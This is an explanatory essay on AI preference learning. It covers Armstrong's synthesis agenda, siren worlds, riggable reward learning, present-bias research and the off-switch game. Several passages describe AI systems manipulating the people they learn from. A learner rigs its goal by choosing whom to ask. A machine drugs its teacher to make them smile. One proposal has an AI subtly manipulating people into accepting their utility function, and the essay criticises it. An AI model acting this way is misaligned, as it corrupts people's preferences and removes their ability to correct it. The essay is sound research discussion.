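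The AI also has to work out what a person's thoughts refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong suggests testing this by prediction. If we can reliably predict how much money Ruth has from some pattern in her brain, that pattern is probably part of her idea of being rich.

### One-step hypotheticals

People have very few of their preferences in mind at any moment. Ruth isn't thinking about her taste in music while she decides whether to pick up her phone. Someone could ask her about it, but asking can create a preference as well as reveal one, especially after a long conversation.

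In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong defines a person's preferences by how they would react to a single short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email. The prompt only has to make them think about the comparison, so they needn't answer. The definition treats each prompt as the first in perhaps a week, so that no earlier prompt has influenced the person. Nobody could carry out so many experiments on one person, so the AI would estimate the reactions.

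A prompt can raise something new, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe of them, but it must not need a long build-up that could sway the person. A reader asked whether someone might answer at random and then stick to that answer to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that this doesn't matter, because the AI wouldn't really ask all these questions. He expects a person's reactions to contradict each other, depending on wording and timing, but not to be random.

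Some preferences could allow persuasion back into the model. Someone who wants to adopt any view they hear a convincing argument for has, in effect, agreed in advance to be persuaded. Armstrong accepts such conditional preferences only if a small amount of information can meet the condition. This limit would exclude the slow seduction in his story about siren worlds, but also any honest argument that takes a long time to explain.

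He also gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious, even if the person feels sure of them. The connotations people attach to their ideas may not hold in those situations. Someone who likes "natural" products, for example, usually assumes that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. If those qualities no longer occur together, it may be better to preserve the person's wish for each of them than the wish for natural products.

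Armstrong would give ambiguous extreme futures a slight penalty, because he thinks they are more likely to bring a large loss than a large gain. He told the Future of Life Institute that he doesn't oppose a hugely transformed future, only one where people's moral categories start to break down. The penalty would apply to the siren world in his original story, which looks strange at first, but not to a siren world that looks familiar.

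### A questioner with something to gain

A machine that is rewarded for giving Ruth what she says she wants has an incentive to influence her answers. If an evening on the phone is easier to provide than a finished novel, the machine will earn more reward by asking her at night, when she is more likely to choose the phone.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analysed this problem with the example of a child choosing a career. The child will adopt whichever goal a parent recommends, and will earn a reward of 10 if the goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so it can earn more by asking the mother, but it would then be choosing its goal instead of discovering it.

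The child would ask the mother even if doing so subtracted 1 point under either goal, because that would still leave 9 points, compared with 1 point from asking the father. Yet losing that point is a waste whichever goal is right, since the child could have avoided the loss by asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the learner can't change, on average, which goal it will end up with. Let *h* be a complete history of what the learner does and observes, *π* its way of choosing actions, and *R* a possible reward function. The process is unriggable if

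Σₕ *P*(*h* | *π*) Σ_R *P*(*R* | *h*) *R*

is the same for every *π*. If each parent is equally likely to say either career, asking either one gives an average of (*R*(banker) + *R*(doctor))/2, so the process is unriggable. When the child knows that the parents will disagree, the average is *R*(banker) or *R*(doctor), depending on whom the child asks.

Looking at a tossed coin works the same way. Before you look, you can't expect looking to make heads more likely, but you can make heads certain by turning the coin over if it lands tails.

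An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the machine will always swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

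Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not change. The child's process meets this condition if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either parent reveals what both think.

They also tested a simulated learner on a small grid. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the learner had this information. Unless it asked one of them, though, it treated "banker" and "doctor" as equally likely goals, so it went straight to the banker's money. It scored 4.9 points by its own count but −0.1 under the correct goal. A second learner, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked, went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

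The second learner's goal is an example of the proposed remedy, which is to define the goal by what would have happened without the machine's interference. A machine told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now could write the note itself. If its goal is instead the reward that would have been written had nobody switched the machine on, it gains nothing by writing the note. One-step hypotheticals are similarly meant to capture what Ruth would think before the questioner has had much chance to change her.

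Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify as they go will almost certainly be riggable, so this protection requires the designers to settle a great deal in advance. In response to *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, Koen Holtman argued that a machine with the fixed goal of making its teacher smile can't influence its goal but has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Even the stronger condition protects only the choice of goal, so people also need protection from how the machine pursues it.

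### Ruth's numbers

Armstrong first tried to combine partial preferences by turning each one into a utility function and adding these functions together. In *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, he explains why this fails. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, this already implies that they prefer A to C, but including that preference explicitly would increase the difference in utility between A and C.

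His replacement is a weighted form of least squares. If *w* is the strength of a preference, the method chooses the utilities that minimise the sum of

*w*(*w* − (*u*(better) − *u*(worse)))²

over all the comparisons, so stronger preferences count for more when they conflict.

Ruth prefers writing over seeing friends (with a strength of 3), seeing friends over using her phone (2), and using her phone over writing (1). A meta-preference changes the weight of a lower-level preference. If she disowns her preference for her phone over writing with a strength of 1, its weight falls to zero, and one model can fit the other two preferences perfectly.

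| Strength of her objection to the phone preference | Writing | Friends | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 or more | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Only the gaps between scores matter, so giving the phone zero doesn't mean that she gets nothing out of it. Even without an objection, friends score slightly higher than the phone, whereas unweighted least squares gave them equal scores. The weights therefore affect the ranking as well as the size of the gaps.

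That makes it important to measure the weights accurately. One of Armstrong's readers noted that people find it hard to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not notice when they fail. The reader wanted a model that could learn about such errors from something other than people's answers to questions.

Armstrong is fairly relaxed about contradictions between preferences, because he thinks a compromise is nearly always possible. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Meta-preferences don't automatically override other preferences, so a vague wish to live up to some formal standard needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

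People may also have preferences about the procedure for combining their preferences. A philosopher might want it to give more weight to higher-level preferences, or to simple ones. Armstrong would allow a rule such as "give simple preferences extra weight", but not "make the final function simple", because these preferences should affect how the method works without dictating its result.

### A robot that sorts bleggs and rubes

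Armstrong tried the whole procedure on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. He invented the robot because he couldn't find an existing AI system whose preferences were suitably muddled but easy enough to inspect. The robot picks up bleggs (blue eggs) and rubes (red cubes) from a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. Its preferences have these average weights.

| Preference | Rubes | Bleggs |
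|---|---|---|
| The right bin is better than the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| The right bin is better than the floor | 12 | 9 |
| The floor is better than the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| The floor is better than the belt | 2 | 0 |
| Each step along the belt is bad | 1 | 1 |

The first three rows are slightly inconsistent. Moving a rube from the wrong bin to the floor and then to the right bin should be worth 24, but the direct comparison gives 20. If the floor counts as zero, the weighted method gives 10.46 for a rube in the right bin and −10.46 for one in the wrong bin, compared with 8.60 and −8.60 for a blegg.

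The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor, so nothing connects the two sets of scores. In such cases, Armstrong gives both sets the same average. A blegg at the start of the belt therefore scores +2, higher than one on the floor, although the robot never expressed that preference.

This rule also causes more serious trouble. A reader of an earlier version imagined someone who would want more social connection if everybody's needs were met, and a good social safety net if they lived in extreme poverty. Neither preference compares rich worlds with poor ones, so the rule gives both sets the same average score. In a comment on *Categorial preferences and utility functions*, another reader objected that near-copies of a world could distort the average. Suppose a good world and a bad one are 2 points apart, so they score 1 and −1. If we add eight near-copies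 of the bad world, the good one's score rises to about 1.8, although that world hasn't improved. More comparisons between the sets would help, but someone has to notice that they are missing.

The robot also has two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This is enough to remove the belt preferences, whose weights are 2 and 1, which also removes the odd scores. The second, with a weight of 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs alike. It moves each remaining weight one point towards equality.

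Finally, the robot has a preference about how its preferences are combined. It sometimes gives different answers to the same question, and it wants less weight given to the preferences on which its answers vary most.

| Points for using the right bin | Rube | Blegg |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| After the meta-preferences | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| If the procedure also fully applies the penalty for varying answers | 9.00 | 8.40 |

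The final function lies somewhere between the last two rows. Its exact position depends on the weight of the robot's wish relative to the default weight of the standard method. The robot's other preferences don't determine how these two weights compare.

In another version, a second robot does the same job. Before they start, the first robot says it won't matter which of them does the sorting. Halfway through, it cares a lot about doing at least its share. If the first robot wants the function to reflect what it will later prefer, the procedure can use that later preference, even though the robot predicted it wrongly.

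Armstrong then considers unfamiliar objects on the belt. The robot could ignore a purple cube, treat it as partly a rube, or put it in a bin between the other two. A purple shape with twenty flat faces is even harder to classify. This robot classes it as closer to a rube because it associates rubes with sharp edges, but another robot could reasonably classify it differently.

When completely strange objects appear, some of them alive or glowing, the robot can press a button to stop them. If only the bins matter, the robot has no reason to press the button, because it can let the objects pass. Under the original belt preferences, it loses 4.44 points when a rube leaves the room and 2 when a blegg does. If an object might count as half of each, the robot could lose about 3.2 points by letting it go, so a cautious robot might press the button. The meta-preference that removed the odd belt scores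 also removed this reason for caution. A person's wish to simplify their values could have the same effect.

### Why build a utility function?

Armstrong knows that human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but he wants to turn them into one, mainly because he thinks it would be stable. As people become better able to modify their own minds, he expects the disadvantages of inconsistency to push them towards utility functions anyway. In that case, it is better to choose a good one now than to let their preferences drift. Utility functions are also easier to transfer from one situation or machine to another.

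The pressure may be weaker than he suggests. A money pump can exploit cyclic preferences only under fairly strict conditions, and a system with gaps in its preferences can avoid some losses by remembering what it has given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that people and AI systems should follow expected utility theory.

Another reader liked the agenda but had a different reason to doubt that a utility function was the right kind of object. Wanting a robot to accept correction is a preference about how it makes decisions. To include that preference in a utility function, we would first have to translate it into a score for states of the world, and every such translation can introduce errors. The reader still agreed that some formal way of combining preferences is necessary and that it might produce a utility function.

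Armstrong says he is constructing this function, not discovering it. Some moral theories hold that there is a correct one, but he thinks none offers an effective way to find it, so relying on such a theory would be dangerous. In the discussion of *A theory of human values*, he says he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for a particular theory, but thinks this very unlikely.

He also isn't looking for the preferences a person would have after refining them until they were all consistent. He told the Future of Life Institute that consistency is easiest for someone with hardly any preferences, so aiming for it risks throwing away things people care about. His method corrects factual mistakes but doesn't improve anyone's character, so a selfish person would get a selfish utility function.

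### Siren worlds as a check on the whole

Armstrong says that some of people's concerns don't fit into partial preferences. One is the fear of siren worlds, the fear that the whole method could approve something terrible. So in his view it makes sense to ask whether the function could be a disaster, even though it is by definition a synthesis of what Ruth wants.

He thinks we could turn this fear into an ordinary meta-preference, perhaps about what an AI acting as devil's advocate could tell us. But that would rather miss the point, and because people only partly understand the danger, it might lose the part they do understand. He therefore keeps the fear outside the synthesis, as one of a few criteria that people or an AI can use to check the result.

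Another reason to keep the preference for avoiding siren worlds outside the function is that, inside it, this would be one weighted preference among many, and high enough scores on the others could outweigh it. It would also become one more test for a siren world to pass. An outside check can reject the function before anyone uses it to search for futures, but only if somebody knows what to look for.

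Combining all of a person's preferences gives some protection against disastrous results. If preferences about pain and freedom combined to recommend killing everyone, the person's strong general preference against that would counteract this. Armstrong also thinks that even a rough version of the function would avoid most disasters. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful human contact because relationships can be painful, but a clever AI would know that people would hate this.

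That argument is persuasive for disasters that people can recognise. Armstrong goes further and suggests that people should be able to understand any way the method might fail. Siren worlds are an exception, because people who inspect one don't recognise it as a failure.

### Can the procedure be completed?

One reader couldn't see how ordinary machine learning could extend a partial preference to every possible world. The reader values positive conscious experiences, but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. People use philosophy to approach such questions, so an AI might need to understand how people do philosophy.

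Armstrong agreed that machine learning wasn't up to the task, but he thought the difficulty belonged to the earlier stage of working out what a person's ideas refer to. That may be right, but it doesn't make the problem easier. He told the Future of Life Institute that the hard problem with human values is that they are underdefined. For example, if a newly elected leader starts behaving like a dictator, people may not know whether this is tyranny they should resist or ordinary democratic politics they should put up with. They may have no preference about the case because they have never considered one quite like it.

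Preferences that refer to themselves cause a different problem. The procedure puts meta-preferences in order, so that each one affects only those below it. But "simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself a simple meta-preference, so it reduces its own weight. "I want a simple moral system" is also simple, and could keep strengthening itself. To prevent such loops, Armstrong starts from a fixed default method that preferences can change only in limited ways. He thinks some version of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows) could deal with outright paradoxes, but he leaves self-referring preferences as an open problem.

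Armstrong is more worried that people tend to reject values because someone else imposed them. If a machine told Ruth, "This is what you really prefer", she might well say no, whatever it had found. He suggests involving people in building the function, so that they are more likely to accept it. He also suggests that if the function seemed safe enough, people might want the AI to subtly manipulate them into accepting it.

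A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function when they disagreed with it, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. This objection seems right, because the rest of the agenda is carefully designed to stop a machine from changing the preferences it is supposed to learn, and a person manipulated into accepting the result could no longer tell anyone that it was wrong.

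Others asked whether anyone needs such a theory. One suggested that a superintelligent AI could work out what people want, so its makers would only need to give it a reason to do so. Armstrong replied that the AI would still need normative assumptions, since someone has to decide whether to go by what people say they want or by what they would agree to after reflection.

### Later work

Armstrong soon began revising the details. The original agenda treated rational thought as just one way people might want to settle their contradictions. In *Toy model #6*, he considered making it an explicit part of the procedure, using one-step hypotheticals to define what counts as rational.

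In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) uses the example of a person bidding for milk or dark chocolate to illustrate the claim that someone's preferences and biases contain more information than their behaviour does. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) also warn against inferring preferences from choices alone.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes his work on what happens when the ideas behind a goal stop fitting the world. He calls this model splintering, and gives the example of the ether, which physicists once relied on and later abandoned. He calls his work on the problem concept extrapolation. The robot's purple cubes and the elected dictator are examples of the same problem.

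## How can a model represent people who distrust themselves too little or too much?

The imaginary robot in Armstrong's toy model wanted less weight given to the preferences its answers varied most on, and the procedure could measure that variation directly. People's doubts about themselves are harder to use because those doubts can also be wrong. Ruth may expect to give in to her phone one night in five but actually give in four nights in five. A model of her therefore needs at least two numbers, one for how reliable her judgement is and one for how reliable she thinks it is.

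### Expecting to be more patient

Economists have studied this gap most closely for present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by a number β. If β is 1, there is no bias. (The full model also discounts the future at a steady rate, which matters little over a few days.)

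O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, added a second number, β̂, the β that a person expects to have in future. A sophisticated person, like Beth avoiding the donut shop, has β̂ = β. A naive one, like Alice walking into it, has β̂ = 1. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, and knows about the problem but underestimates it.

Suppose Ruth has a chore that takes 10 units of effort on the day and brings 13 units of benefit later, and that β = 0.7 and β̂ = 0.9. On Sunday she wants to do it on Monday, because the effort and the benefit are both in the future and the benefit is larger. She expects that on Monday the benefit will feel like 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, which is more than 10. So when a friend offers to make sure she does it, for a small fee, she declines. On Monday the benefit feels like 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, which is less than 10, so she doesn't do the chore.

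If she had known her β, she would have paid up to 0.7 × (13 − 10) = 2.1 on Sunday for the friend's help. If she had thought 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely, she would have paid up to about half that. The size of her mistake matters less than whether the chore's benefit falls between 11.1 and 14.3, the range in which she wrongly predicts what she will do. Above that range she would do the chore anyway, and below it she would correctly expect to skip it.

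O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a partially naive person is certain of the wrong β̂ and expects to go on believing it. They call this "complete naivete about her naivete". They suspect that people sometimes notice their own over-optimism, but think the assumption is realistic enough and keeps the model manageable. It fits Ruth less well, because she is unsure whether she will give in.

Their main results concern people with several tasks to choose from. Suppose Ruth could improve a weak chapter with a quick edit, which takes 10 units of effort and makes every later day better by 5. If she waits until tomorrow, the effort feels like 7, which saves her 3, but she loses a day's benefit, which feels like 3.5. So she would do the edit today. But suppose she then thinks of a full rewrite, which takes 30 units of effort and makes every later day better by 10. With many days ahead, the rewrite is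 better, so she drops the edit. Waiting a day saves her 9 and loses her only 7, so she leaves the rewrite until tomorrow. She expects to do it then because she thinks she will be more patient, and waiting would save her only 3 and lose her 9. However, she makes the same calculation every day and never does either task. A sophisticated Ruth would put the rewrite off for one day at most, because a two-day delay would lose her 14 and save her only 9.

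People who know they have a problem can also choose a remedy that is too weak. If the benefit of Ruth's chore were 11, she would expect it to feel like 9.9 on the day, just short of the 10 needed for her to do it. She might agree to pay a friend 1 if she failed, and think that was more than enough. But the benefit actually feels like 7.7, so she would need a fine of more than 2.3. Avoiding a fine of 1 brings the total to only 8.7, so she skips the chore and pays.

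*When Commitment Fails* describes a similar pattern in a savings scheme whose clients chose their own penalties for missing the target. Bank savings rose a lot on average, but 55% of clients defaulted. People who scored as sophisticated about their bias were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. This fits the idea that people who are only partly aware of their bias choose penalties that are too small.

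### What a smaller menu reveals

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) look for signs of self-distrust in people's preferences over menus, which are sets of options they will choose from later. Someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning, but expects to crave a hamburger by lunchtime, would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. An ordinary chooser wouldn't mind having a hamburger on the menu, because they could ignore it. The preference for a menu without hamburgers lets other people observe a second-order desire.

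Gul and Pesendorfer represent such a person with two functions. The first, *u*, scores each meal as the person would if they could commit in advance, and the second, *v*, measures how tempting each meal is. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* can each be any meal on the menu. The person picks the meal with the highest *u* + *v*, and pays a cost of self-control if it isn't the most tempting one.

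Suppose the vegetarian meal has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 5. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10, and one with only the hamburger is worth 4. With both on the menu, the person eats the vegetarian meal, because its *u* + *v* is 10 and the hamburger's is 9, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 5, to 5. If the hamburger's *v* rises to 8, the person gives in and eats it, and the menu is worth 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

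The formula assumes set betweenness, which means that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. This rules out people who find a long menu more tempting than anything on it, and people who want to keep their options open because they don't know what they will feel like eating.

An advantage of this approach is that the person's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, so removing the hamburger plainly makes them better off. In a model where preferences change, somebody has to decide whether the morning self or the lunchtime self counts. But a person's choice of menu reveals only the temptation they expect. When Ruth declined her friend's help with the chore, she would have looked like someone who is never tempted.

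### How sure are people of their own answers?

Both models treat self-distrust as a forecast about behaviour, but people can also doubt a judgement as they make it. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) defines this doubt as a person's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given what they know. The experiments involved more than 3,000 people. In one task, participants priced a lottery and then said how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a dollar-wide range around that price.

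Participants expressed some doubt about more than 80% of their lottery decisions. Those who expressed more doubt also varied their choices more when they faced the same problem again, so their doubts were informative. More complicated problems produced more doubt.

People who doubted their answers tended to err toward the middle. Enke and Graeber suggest that people who can't work out an answer exactly combine a rough impression with a default near the middle. If someone gives the impression a weight of 60% and starts from a default of 50%, a true chance of 90% becomes 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%, and a true chance of 10% becomes 26%. The same person therefore looks pessimistic about likely events and optimistic about unlikely ones. When people felt no doubt about a lottery decision, the typical answer showed almost none of this distortion.

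This suggests that a model of someone's preferences could be improved simply by asking how sure they are of each rating and giving more weight to the surer ones. A standard rule weights each rating by one over the square of its likely error. If Ruth says her likely error is 1 point in one mood and 2 in the other, the surer of her morning and night ratings gets four times the weight.

| | Morning rating | Night rating | Average if surer in the morning | Average if surer at night |
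|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Friends | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Phone | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The method works if Ruth is less sure of herself at night. If the phone makes her feel certain, the method does more damage than a plain average would. Enke and Graeber's results come from lotteries, statistical puzzles and forecasts, none of which were designed to make people feel confident. A siren world would make the inspector feel confident, because each of the inspector's doubts turns into further evidence in its favour.

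Doubt also affects who takes advice. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) report that when an expert recommends more patience, people who worry that they may be choosing badly are twice as likely to take the advice. This is useful if the people who worry are the ones who need the advice, but it does little for those who are confidently wrong.

### How accurate is people's self-distrust?

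The clearest way to find out how well people know their own bias is to ask them what they will choose and then let them choose. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people decided over seven weeks how many dull transcription tasks to do for various wages. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was for a later date, which implies a β of 0.83. Their predictions showed that they understood only 9–18% of this bias, according to an abstract on Rabin's website.

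Later experiments produced quite different figures. The table compares them using the share of the bias that people foresee, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). For Ruth and her chore, this share would be a third.

| Study | Actual β | Expected β̂ | Share foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin, transcription | 0.83 | – | 9–18% |
| Carrera and colleagues, gym visits | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Fedyk, own effort | 0.82 | 1.03 | None |
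| Fedyk, other people's effort | 0.82 | 0.87 | 72% |
| Cerrone and colleagues, transcription | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 57–67% |

Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, found that people expected no present bias in themselves but predicted it fairly well in others. People are also better at spotting inconsistency in other people's moral judgements than in their own, so a friend's estimate of Ruth's reliability may be more accurate than her own.

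Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found much more self-knowledge. They argue that earlier experiments had to assume people are equally biased about work and about money. In their experiment, people were clearly biased about work but, on average, hardly at all about money. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and had predicted they would choose 10% fewer. But the experiment lasted only three days, and it is probably easier to predict tomorrow's choice than next week's. The difference between β and β̂ was also too small to be statistically reliable with about 80 participants.

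About three quarters of these participants were right about the direction of their bias. The rest expected to be biased towards the present when they were biased towards the future, or vice versa. So some people distrust themselves for a fault they don't have, and a model that assumed everybody was over-optimistic would correct them in the wrong direction.

It is a little puzzling that this over-optimism survives experience. *Learning about one's self* describes an experiment in which people at first underestimated their bias but learned from their first day of work about as well as a Bayesian would, even when the second day's task was different. O'Donoghue and Rabin allow that someone might learn about their weakness in general and still underestimate it each time. Faulty memory could also contribute. Cerrone and colleagues cite a finding that people who exaggerate how often they have exercised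 are less aware of their bias. McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026), in *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, have registered an experiment on whether people recognise present bias in their past as well as their future behaviour.

### Do people who bind themselves know their own weakness?

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Economists have often treated a wish for such restrictions as proof of self-knowledge. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). According to their 2019 working paper, they offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more, so the obvious reason to take it is to put pressure on oneself. 64% took it when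 the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

They also offered people $80 on condition that they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Hardly anyone needs help to avoid the gym, yet between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues ruled out the explanations that people had mixed up the two kinds of contract or hadn't been paying attention. They think people have only a rough sense of what such contracts are worth to them, so some accept a bad one by mistake.

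Whether members chose a contract was only weakly related to their actual or perceived bias. Some members received a record of their past visits and a warning that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come. This raised the share of their bias they foresaw from 30% to 49%, but made them less likely to take a contract to exercise more. That makes sense if people who see their weakness clearly also realize they may miss the target and lose $80.

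Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who took the contracts were worse off by about $8 to $19 each on average, although many exercised more. This estimate rests on the normative assumption that a person's long-run view of exercise is the correct one, but losing $80 for nothing is bad on almost any view.

A more recent study of pawnshop customers suggests the same thing. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) found that a measure of present bias did not predict who chose to repay in regular instalments. The measure came from hypothetical questions, so this is fairly weak evidence.

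Carrera and colleagues also propose a better test. If someone expects to visit the gym eight times, a bonus of $1 per visit should be worth about $8 to them. If they would pay more, they must value the push it gives them. On average, members valued each extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00, which suggests that they knew something about their weakness. So Ruth leaving her phone with a neighbour is some evidence that she distrusts herself, but a model would learn more from what she would pay for the arrangement and what she expects to happen without it.

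### Doubting the doubt

Suppose Ruth decides that her judgement at night is right 70% of the time. She used her judgement to reach that figure, so perhaps she should doubt the figure too. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that each new doubt of this kind weakens the original belief further, until nothing is left of it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because doubt about the 70% figure can raise it as well as lower it. If Ruth thinks she is equally likely to be someone who is right 90% of the time or someone who is right 50% of the time, her chance of being right tonight is still 70%. The extra doubt makes a difference over many nights. If she knew her reliability was 70% and her errors were independent, she would have a 3% chance of making ten good decisions in a row. If she doesn't know whether she is right 90% or 50% of the time, the chance is 17%, because she may be the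 more reliable sort. She also has more to gain from keeping a record, since she would soon learn from it which sort she is.

A harder question is how doubt should affect a judgement that happens to be sound. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own thinking "higher-order evidence", and they often discuss it using Adam Elga's example of a pilot. The pilot correctly calculates that there is enough fuel to reach a distant airfield, then learns that the plane is high enough for a lack of oxygen to impair people's reasoning without their noticing.

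One view, calibrationism, is that the pilot's confidence should match the success rate of people in that condition. If they get such sums right 60% of the time, the pilot should be 60% confident. David Christensen has defended the central idea, that the pilot has to set the calculation aside, however good it is. This advice is sensible for someone who can't tell good reasoning from bad at the time. But the recommended confidence depends on which group the pilot is compared with, because pilots at that altitude, experienced pilots and pilots doing simple sums may all have different success rates.

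Thomas Kelly and Michael Titelbaum have defended a view closer to the opposite. On their view, a pilot who reasoned correctly from the fuel gauge and the map need not abandon the conclusion, because the gauge and the map still support it. But a pilot who made a mistake would feel just as entitled to carry on.

A third view treats the two questions separately, so the evidence may support both "there is enough fuel" and "I am probably in no state to judge the evidence". Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued for a version of this view, but Sophie Horowitz objects that it leads to very odd behaviour. The pilot would fly on while admitting that their evidence probably didn't justify it, and would have to attribute a safe landing to luck.

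The dispute looks different to somebody modelling Ruth because, unlike the pilot, she isn't short of oxygen. If an observer can check her reasons, such as her claim that scrolling leaves her miserable the next day, the reasons should count and her doubts about them matter less. If nobody can check them, her success rate in similar cases is the best guide available. The third view may be a poor rule for the pilot, but it is a good way to keep records, because a model can revise Ruth's doubt later if it stores the doubt separately from her rating instead of storing only a discounted rating.

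### When should a machine defer to her?

A machine that helps Ruth has to decide whether to follow her judgement or its own. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simple case in which a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the robot never loses by letting them decide, and it gains if it is unsure whether the plan is good. This advantage shrinks as the person becomes less reliable.

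Suppose a plan is worth either +10 or −10 to Ruth, and the machine thinks it is good with probability *p*. She recognises a good or bad plan correctly with probability *r*. Then

acting alone is worth 10(2*p* − 1)

deferring is worth 10(*p* + *r* − 1).

So deferring is better whenever Ruth's reliability, *r*, is greater than the machine's confidence, *p*. If *p* is 0.7, acting alone is worth 4.

| Ruth's reliability | Value of deferring |
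|---|---|
| 100% | 7 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 50% | 2 |

If she says she is 90% reliable but is really 60% reliable, a machine that uses her figure will defer to her and get 3 instead of 4. If she says 60% but is really 90% reliable, it will overrule her and get 4 instead of 6. In this example, underestimating her reliability does more harm than overestimating it.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that works out what the person wants can do better than one that simply obeys. They also found that this advantage can disappear if the robot is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are, and they recommended erring on the side of obedience. The formula above shows why. If the machine is 95% sure of its plan and Ruth is 90% reliable, it will overrule her.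 But if plans like this one are actually good only 60% of the time, acting alone is worth 2, while deferring would have been worth 5.

A machine could avoid relying on Ruth's word by keeping a record of her decisions. Suppose it treats her claim of 90% as equivalent to having seen her make ten decisions and get nine right. If she then gets 60 of the next 100 right, its estimate falls to 69/110, or 63%. But somebody has to say which of the hundred decisions were right, and the machine can't work that out from her behaviour, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

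An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Ruth might judge ordinary plans correctly 90% of the time and still be fooled by every plan designed to impress her. If the machine chooses which plans to show her, her record with ordinary plans is a poor guide to how well she will judge the ones it picks. If the machine is free to act alone whenever she seems unreliable, it has an incentive to make her doubt herself, just as a machine rewarded for satisfying her has an incentive to ask her at night.

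People can admit that their judgement is unreliable without agreeing to let an AI decide for them. *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) discusses an economist who can't decide whether to accept a job at a more prestigious university. An AI with masses of data about her could choose the job that she would later say had made her happier. Bloom and Paul think many people would refuse to let the AI choose, even if they believed it was the better judge, because they want to make important decisions themselves. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable using the AI's analysis if they had the final say. Paul doubts that this is enough, because someone choosing a new life also wants to imagine what living it would be like, and the choice may change what they care about. A model of Ruth should therefore record separately how much she wants to decide for herself and how good she is at deciding.

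### Misjudging how common sirens are

An inspector choosing between futures has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the earlier numerical example, one world in a million is a siren, with a true value of −100 and a top score. Suppose the inspector knows that sirens exist but thinks only one world in a billion is one. The table shows what the inspector would expect from picking at random among the worlds above a given score, and what they would actually get.

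| Worlds scoring above | Sirens expected | Actual sirens | Average value expected | Actual average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00004% | 0.04% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.009% | 8% | 3.1 | −5 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 73% | 3.4 | −72 |
| 8 | 11% | 99% | −8 | −99 |

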